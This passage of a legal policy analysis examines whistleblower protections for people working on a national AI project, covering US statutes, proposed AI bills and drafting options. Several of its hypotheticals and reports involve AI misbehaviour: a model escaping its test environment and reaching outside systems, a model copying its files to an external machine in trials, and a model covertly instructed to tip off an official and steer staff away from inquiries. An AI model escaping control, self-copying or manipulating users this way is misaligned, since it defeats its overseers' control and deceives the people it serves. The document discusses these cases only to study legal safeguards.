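A compulsory order might also exceed the government's authority. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a respectable argument for demanding Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, because only the terms would change. Forcing the company to retrain the model looks much more like demanding a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize. The argument against forced retraining could help the company in court but would do little for the researcher. Under California law he has to show that obeying would break a law, and a company can lawfully do work that the government had no power to compel. He would still have to prove that the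 surveillance itself was illegal.

#### The danger that breaks no law

Suppose a scientist believes that the next model could escape the computers it runs on, and no law forbids training it.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They doubt that current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government.

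All the federal statutes in the table protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse worries that this is difficult to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the risks and cannot say when they will arrive. Sayidali and colleagues answer that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe. A worker also needs to show only a reasonable belief, which serious scientists can hold while disagreeing with each other. The wording of the warning would still matter a great deal, because "This model may one day be uncontrollable" is unlikely to count as specific. A scientist would do better to report that in 6 of 50 trials the model copied its files to a machine outside the test, and that Monday's run will use the same setup with an internet connection.

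Dangers to national security are harder to report under these rules, because the category for dangers covers only public health or safety. The scientist might report that anyone on the night shift could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model could help someone build a weapon, its theft would arguably endanger public safety. Otherwise, she would have to report the problem as gross mismanagement.

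A federal employee could take an unclassified warning to a newspaper, but a national project would probably classify most of the evidence. A scientist at a defense contractor could report to any of the seven recipients, even if the dangerous model had nothing to do with the Defense Department.

She might be allowed to refuse to start the run only at the Energy Department laboratory, and only if she followed the steps in part 708. Colleagues who thought the run was safe would be the main witnesses against her.

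Section 3234(c) is unusual in protecting reports of mismanagement that is not gross. A scientist at an intelligence contractor whose warning was too vague to count as reporting a specific danger could instead report that managers had skipped the planned tests. But the section does not let her go to court if they fire her.

An employee of a company with no federal contract would have very little whistleblower protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe how OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees called for a "right to warn" in 2024 because ordinary protections focus on illegal activity. California's SB 53 protects some warnings about AI, but only when the possible harm is catastrophic. A small Defense Department contract for unrelated work would improve the employee's position, because section 4701 would then protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

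Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a formal dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections. Relying on that channel alone would be risky for the scientist. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers the use of dissent channels. If the scientist works for a contractor, the panel's technical reviewers may not count as people responsible for dealing with misconduct. Sending the same memo to an inspector general would avoid the problem.

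#### The hidden instructions

Suppose an employee is checking the version of a model that a whole department uses and finds undocumented instructions. The instructions are to alert one senior official whenever staff ask about his conduct, and to steer those staff away from opening an inquiry.

Aschenbrenner wanted government control partly because he feared what a chief executive could do with a very powerful AI system. A public official could abuse such a system too, and a few lines of text in a widely used model could do what would otherwise take many loyal subordinates. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might work, has a chapter on the chain of command.

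Whether the instructions are illegal depends on how they got into the model. If the company concealed them from its customer, it may have committed fraud. If it added them in return for favorable treatment, it may have paid a bribe. Federal ethics rules also forbid officials to use their office for private gain. Abuse of authority is the more reliable category, because secret instructions that protect one official from scrutiny should meet even the narrower definition that applies to contractors. The case would be less clear if the official were the President. His lawyers could argue that a model used by the executive branch should follow its elected head, though they would then have to explain why the instructions were secret.

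In this case the legal form matters most for who makes the final decision.

- A federal employee depends on the Office of Special Counsel to investigate. Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. She can eventually take her own case to the board and a court of appeals.
- At a defense contractor, the Secretary decides first. If he is the official in question, he can refuse relief, but she can then ask for a jury.
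- An Energy Department laboratory offers the same route through section 4712. If the official works in the White House, though, she is more exposed than at a defense contractor, because section 4712's exception for binding orders is wider.
- At an intelligence contractor, the agency head has the last word on her job and the Director of National Intelligence controls the route to Congress. If either is the official she accuses, she has no independent decision-maker whose ruling binds them.
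- At a company with no federal contract, she would need to identify a law that the instructions break before state law would help.

Under the November 2026 executive order, a committee's request to a contractor for the model's instructions would also alert the White House, where the official being reported may work or have friends. The whistleblower should therefore give an inspector general the details before any committee sends the contractor a letter.

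This kind of evidence is also easy to destroy. Someone can delete a text file of instructions, so she should note its name, location and version and ask the inspector general to have it preserved. Copying the model could be a serious crime. If someone trained the loyalty into the model, no written instructions will exist, and she will have only examples of the model's behavior. A company could call those examples random errors, so she would need enough of them, compared with the model's answers about other officials, to make her suspicion reasonable.

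### A lab with both military and intelligence customers

A leading lab would probably have more than one customer. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If a lab has even one contract with an intelligence element, the intelligence exclusion could apply to anyone on its staff, subject to the exclusion's two tests.

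Those tests suit a company that makes trucks for one customer and antennas for another, but a general-purpose model is a single product that every customer uses. Suppose three engineers at the same lab each discover that the model leaks confidential data and report it separately.

| Where the engineer found the flaw | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Testing the model for Army logistics | Section 4701, unless the company shows that the report relates to an NSA activity |
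| Preparing the model for the NSA | Section 3234(c), because she found the flaw while serving the NSA |
| Working on the commercial version, with no government customer | Section 4701 only if the leak is a danger to public safety or otherwise concerns a Defense Department contract or its funds |

The company would argue that the Army engineer's report also relates to the NSA, since the NSA uses the same model. If that were right, having one intelligence customer could exclude almost every report about the model from section 4701. The better reading is that a flaw in a product is not an "activity" of each agency that buys it, but no court seems to have considered the question for software. Her report would be safer if it described the effect on the Army and left out the NSA.

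Time sheets could become important evidence, because they show whose work an engineer was doing when she found the flaw. She should also note the date and the project. Anyone unsure which law applies could sensibly report to the Defense Department's inspector general. Section 4701 allows a report to any inspector general, and that office very probably also counts as an "appropriate" one under section 3234(c), since the NSA belongs to the department.

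#### Moving a program from one agency to another

Officials can change which law covers a program by transferring it to another agency. Suppose an engineer finds faked test results in May 2027, while the program belongs to the Army, and the NSA takes it over on July 1.

If she reports the results in June, section 4701 protects her, and a dismissal in August would still be a reprisal for a protected disclosure. If she waits until August to report, the discovery test does not exclude her, because she was working for the Army when she found the evidence. But the faked results now concern an NSA program, so the company can argue that her report relates to an NSA activity. The statute does not specify the date on which to judge whether it does. A judge could use the date of the misconduct, which would favor her, or the date of her report. It would be safer for her to report before the transfer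 if she can.

If the Army takes the program back from the NSA, section 4701 still excludes her report of evidence she found while the NSA controlled the program, because the discovery test has no end date.

If the lab were part of a federal agency, the President could designate it as an intelligence unit after an employee had reported misconduct but before anyone punished her. Section 2302 would then no longer cover the punishment, and she would also lose her refusal right. The President may have good reasons for the designation, and an employee would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

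### Whether secrecy and speed justify less protection

The argument for narrower rights starts with espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* contends that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner expects decisions in the last stages to be more like fighting a war than ordinary regulation. Judges have some sympathy for this view. According to MeriTalk, when the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the Anthropic designations in April, it gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a conflict than to the company's financial losses. If courts are reluctant to second-guess the military's choice of AI supplier, they may be just as reluctant to examine why a secret AI project removed one of its engineers.

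Secrecy is a good reason to restrict who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to deny protection to someone who reported to an inspector general with the right clearance. Removing that protection would not stop any theft, because spies do not pass secrets through an inspector general's hotline. A reprisal claim would not slow the project down either, because it begins only after a dismissal.

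The objection is much stronger against a power to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any staff member halt a training run, but concedes that someone could use this power to sabotage the project under the guise of safety. She would therefore require a senior official's approval for any pause longer than an hour. That may or may not prevent sabotage, but an engineer without whistleblower protection would hesitate to pause a run even for an hour.

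A national project would also weaken the protection that the job market now gives AI researchers, who can usually find work at another lab if they fall out with their own. If the government gathered the leading researchers and most of the computing power into one project, a dismissed scientist might have nowhere else to do the same work, and the rules on secrecy and leaving could keep her from explaining why she left. Legal protection would therefore be more valuable to staff under Aschenbrenner's conditions.

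A mistaken refusal during an emergency would do the most harm in a core team of a few hundred, where some specialists would be hard to replace. But Aschenbrenner also expects AI systems to be doing most of the lab's work by then. If he is right, a researcher's refusal would cause little delay, because an AI system could take over the task. For the same reason, refusal would be a weaker check on an unlawful order, and oversight would depend more on the few people still able to see what the systems were doing and report it.

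## Writing stronger protections for a national AI project

The statute, charter or contract for a national AI project could give everyone who works on it the same whistleblower rights, which would make the project's legal form matter much less. Lawmakers have already written some usable wording for private AI companies, but they did not write it for secret work.

### Rules written for AI companies

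The closest federal model is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill by Chuck Grassley and five other senators. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Both proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The main state model, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026.

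| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | California's SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Violations of law | Any breach of federal law connected with AI | Breaches of SB 53's own safety and transparency rules |
| Dangers that break no law | A failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only from a "catastrophic risk" |
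| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, and managers | California's Attorney General, any federal authority, and managers |
| Refusing an order | Not covered | Not covered, though California's general law protects refusing to break the law |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs; a jury trial if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days | Damages, legal fees, and a court order protecting the worker while the case continues |

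The federal bill also protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal a leading AI system, and it makes agreements to arbitrate such disputes unenforceable.

The bill protects a report of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger rather than a report of the danger itself, and a company's lawyer could exploit that wording. Suppose a scientist emails her manager on the day she concludes that the next model could escape. Nobody has had time to respond badly, so the company could say that she reported no failure. Fuerst, the Atlanta housing lawyer, lost her case for a similar reason. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reads the bill as protecting disclosures of the danger. That is surely what its sponsors want, and a drafter who borrows the clause should make it explicitly protect those disclosures.

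SB 53 sets a much higher bar. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large it is. On a national project, the danger might well come from a model following an official's instructions.

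It is also unclear which employees SB 53 covers. According to LawAI, a court could read the law to cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. The law does not cover outside contractors who test models for dangerous abilities.

Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026. Like SB 53, it requires developers to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

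Two other federal proposals offer less. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as making the leading state whistleblower laws national standards. But the draft would protect only people who report violations of federal law, and Bullock notes that state laws already protect those reports. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If a court applied that bar to SB 53's whistleblower chapter, staff who warn about dangers that break no law would lose its protection, and the draft would not replace it. Bullock says Trahan's office has shown some willingness to strengthen the whistleblower section.

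The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protection. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. SB 53's ban on retaliation is not one of these duties, so it would probably survive. But part of the ban protects workers who report breaches of SB 53's transparency rules, and without those rules they would have no breach to report.

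### Whether they would reach a classified project

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no intelligence exclusion. If it became law, an engineer whose company builds models for the NSA could take a reprisal claim to a jury, which section 3234(c) does not allow. The bill also has no exception for nondiscretionary directives, so a company could not defend a reprisal by pointing to an official's order.

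The bill would do less for staff the government employs directly. It defines an employer as a "person" who pays the worker, and the Supreme Court presumes that "person" excludes the federal government (*Return Mail v. Postal Service*, 2019). The bill also would not bind a government official who wants a contractor's engineer removed, because the official does not pay her.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" and has no instructions for reporting classified evidence. Inspectors general are the natural people to receive such reports, but they are not on its list of recipients. Many of their offices have agents who can make arrests, so they probably count as law enforcement agencies, but the bill should name them rather than leave that to a judge.

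SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. An agency could therefore displace much of the law with one sentence in a contract. A drafter who wants to preserve it can include a clause under which nothing in the contract limits a worker's rights under state law.

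Even without such a conflict, a worker could not give classified evidence to California's Attorney General, who has no authority to receive it. But she could use SB 53 after reporting to a federal inspector general, who counts as a federal authority.

Federal whistleblower law does not automatically displace state law. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court let a nuclear worker who had reported contamination sue over the reprisal under state law, even though a federal statute already banned it. But a state cannot write special rules for the federal project. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a workers' compensation law that made claims easier only for people doing federal work at Hanford.

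SB 53 might still apply if the project moved to federal land, because since 1940 the federal government has normally had to formally accept jurisdiction over a site. The drafter should check the site's jurisdictional status before anyone moves there. Congress could also extend state whistleblower laws to federal land, as it has done with state workers' compensation laws.

### Choices for the drafter

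#### Whom the rules cover

Rules that apply to everyone who works on the project would avoid the sorting by agency that sections 4701, 4712 and 3234(c) require. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), contains useful wording for this. Its definition of a contract includes any "other agreement" to develop, train, test or host a model for the Defense Department, so it would cover the "other transaction" agreements that section 4701 probably misses. If "the Department" were changed to "any federal agency", the definition would also cover any agency that took over the program from the NSA.

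The same bill lists incidents that a drafter could make reportable, including stolen model weights, tampering with a model's instructions or safety filters, and dangerous behavior that the department did not know about. But the tampering clause covers only "unauthorized" changes. An official who instructed a model to protect him from scrutiny would say he had authorized the change, so the list should also include undisclosed instructions.

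#### A right to refuse

The refusal clause in the contractor bills does not mention reasonable belief or dangers that break no law. New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. A contract could combine that standard with the project's own rules:

> The Contractor shall not penalize a worker for refusing an order that the worker reasonably believes would violate a law, regulation, executive order or written safety limit of the Project, if the worker tells a supervisor or the Inspector General why.

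The words "written safety limit" would protect workers when a danger breaks no law. If the project's rules forbid connecting a model to the internet after it has tried to copy itself, an engineer could refuse to make the connection without proving that anyone would die. The limits would have to be specific, and managers could not be allowed to waive them when a case arises.

The main objection to the clause is that a few irreplaceable specialists could use it to veto government policy. The clause would not protect staff who simply oppose military uses of AI, because it covers only unlawful orders and breaches of the limits. A dishonest objector could still cite a limit as a pretext, so the contract should let managers reassign the task immediately and ask the inspector general for a quick opinion.

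The worker also needs a way to enforce the promise. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court did not let health clinics sue to enforce a drug-pricing contract between the government and manufacturers, although the contract was meant to benefit the clinics. The government's contract with the company should therefore require it to repeat the promise in every employment agreement, which would give each worker her own contract to enforce.

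#### An inspector general for the project

Congress has created inspectors general for single programs before, including the reconstruction of Iraq and the 2008 bank rescue. An inspector general for the AI project could hire investigators who understand the technology and hold the right clearances. But a small office that oversees one project may grow close to it, and would lose its budget when the project ended. The Defense Department's inspector general is slower but can criticize one program without risking its own future.

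Protecting the inspector general from dismissal is harder. Congress could set a fixed term and let the President remove the inspector general only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down a similar limit for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), but upheld one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) for a prosecutor with a single, temporary assignment. An inspector general who investigates and recommends looks more like that prosecutor, but the Court may not agree.

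The statute should therefore also say what happens after a dismissal. For example, it could require the office to send copies of every open reprisal file to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The President cannot remove the GAO's head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. But Congress can, and under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that means the Comptroller General cannot carry out laws. The GAO could therefore investigate and report, but it could not order a company to rehire anyone.

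#### A direct route to Congress

The simplest fix for the urgent concern procedure is to have the inspector general send a credible complaint to the committees and the Director on the same day. The Director could add comments later but could not delay the complaint.

A stronger version would let lab employees report directly to congressional committees. The statute should name the committees, require each to keep at least two cleared staff members to receive reports, and provide a secure room outside the lab. If the statute only allowed reports to "Congress" in general, a worker could send secrets to someone who isn't authorized to see them.

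More people would learn the project's secrets this way, and some members of Congress have made secrets public, as Torricelli did in 1995. A worker who has seen only part of a program may also misunderstand it. The committee can correct a misunderstanding by questioning the agency, but it cannot ask about a problem it has never heard of.

#### Lawyers and judges who can see the evidence

A worker who cannot describe a classified order to her lawyer will get poor advice on whether to obey it. The government decides which lawyers may see classified information, and courts are reluctant to intervene. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist, wrote a book about China's nuclear weapons and wanted his lawyer to see the passages the government had censored. A trial judge ordered the government to allow this, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the order in 2003 and told the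 judge to try to decide the case without the lawyer's help.

The project could instead pay for a small group of outside lawyers with security clearances before any dispute arises. A body outside the project, such as a court, should select the group, and workers should choose their lawyer from it. If the agency controlled the list, it could remove lawyers after difficult cases and would soon be left with compliant ones.

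Federal judges do not need clearances to review classified evidence. Since 1980 the Classified Information Procedures Act has let them replace secret documents with unclassified summaries in criminal trials, but it does not cover civil suits. If the government refuses to release even a summary, a criminal court can dismiss the charges. The equivalent in a reprisal case, ruling against the company, would not work because it would punish the company for the government's secrecy. A whistleblower statute for the project could make the agency pay the award instead.

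Congress would also have to say plainly that its procedure replaces the state secrets privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a surveillance law with its own procedure for secret evidence did not displace the privilege, partly because the law never mentioned the privilege.

A specialist panel would keep the evidence among fewer people and could learn the technology. But the secret court that approved the collection of Americans' phone records heard only from government lawyers for decades. A panel would need a lawyer with a security clearance to represent the worker, and the power to issue binding orders, which the external review panels lack.

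#### Pay while the case runs

SB 53 lets a judge issue an order early in the case to protect a worker's job if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider how the retaliation might discourage other staff from reporting, and the order stays in force during an appeal. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add early court orders under the same standard to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

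The bill may already allow something close to this, because it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law that lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before a full hearing. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce those early orders, so an explicit clause would help. The borrowed procedure also gives a worker only 90 days to complain.

On a secret project, temporary reinstatement will often mean paid leave or unclassified work, because a judge is unlikely to order the government to readmit someone to the project. Federal mine safety law provides a precedent. A miner who files a reprisal complaint gets the job back during the case unless the complaint is frivolous, and the parties often agree that the miner will be paid without working.

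Paying whistleblowers while their complaints are investigated can be expensive. If a case took as long as the Goldbelt investigation, an engineer earning $150,000 a year would receive about $356,000 before anyone decided whether she was right. Some people would file weak complaints to get that money. Requiring reasonable cause, as SB 53 does, would screen out many of them, and the statute could cap the payments at a year. The agency could also let the company bill the government for her salary during the investigation, so that the company would lose nothing by keeping her.

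#### Orders to remove a worker

The contractor bills would bar officials from ordering reprisals, and a contract could make such orders harder to disguise. Under such a contract, only the contracting officer could demand an employee's removal, and would have to do so in writing, give reasons, and send a copy to the inspector general. The inspector general would have five working days to object. If security officers suspected spying, they could cut off the employee's access at once and give their reasons afterward.

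The contract should also say that an order to take someone off the project never requires the company to fire them, so that the company cannot use such an order to excuse a dismissal. Managers who think five days is too long to keep a disruptive employee can send the person home with pay, which costs little compared with losing a reprisal case.

### The President's control of secrets

The Justice Department would probably object to a direct route to Congress, as it did to the Senate's bill in the 1990s. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and the Supreme Court observed in *Egan* that the President's authority over access to secrets does not depend on a grant from Congress. On this view, a direct route would let hundreds of employees decide who may learn the nation's most dangerous secrets, and the President could not overrule them.

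The objection does not apply to most of the choices above. A refusal discloses nothing, and a company can keep paying an engineer without letting her see any documents. The dispute is about whether employees can go directly to congressional committees, whether courts can order a clearance restored, and whether the government can be forced to clear a particular lawyer.

On those points, Congress has good arguments of its own. The Constitution gives it power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and it has legislated on secrecy before, including in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted information about nuclear weapons. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court said that Congress could set its own classification procedures, subject to whatever limits executive privilege imposes. Since 1912, a statute has protected federal employees' right to give information to Congress,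 though the executive branch does not accept that it covers classified material.

A President who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the President alone. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned the recognition of foreign governments, but it has not extended that ruling to classified information. A law that sends evidence to cleared staff on named committees, under the executive branch's security rules, leaves the President in charge of classification and interferes little with military command. It is therefore easier to defend than a right to inform any member of Congress.

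The question remains open because the two branches usually settle these disputes without a court ruling. The drafter should put the direct channel in its own section with a severability clause, so that a judge could strike it down and leave the other protections in place. The President can also remove the problem by authorizing the named committee staff in advance, but a later President could withdraw that authorization.

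### What a contract can do without Congress

If the government takes over a lab quickly, the contract may come long before any statute.

| Protection | What an agency can do by contract or order | What needs an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Require the company to promise it in every employment agreement | A right that binds every agency and survives a change of contract |
| Inspector general | Name the office that takes complaints and require the company to open its records | A new office with a fixed term and limits on removal |
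| Committees | Give named staff standing permission to receive reports, with the President's approval | A right that the executive branch cannot withdraw |
| Lawyers | Sponsor clearances and pay fees | An outside body's right to choose the lawyers |
| Deciding cases | Have the company accept rulings by cleared arbitrators | Federal court jurisdiction, and a replacement for the state secrets privilege |
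| Interim pay | Reimburse the company for salaries during an investigation | Reinstatement orders that a court can enforce |
| Removal orders | Limit who may give them and require written reasons | Damages from the government when an official causes a reprisal |

The agency and the company can agree to change the protections in their contract, and both may want the whistleblower gone. A promise in the worker's own employment agreement is safer, because the company normally cannot take back rights that she has already used. Her agreement should also say that later changes to the agency's contract with the company do not reduce her protection for anything she reported or refused to do before the change.
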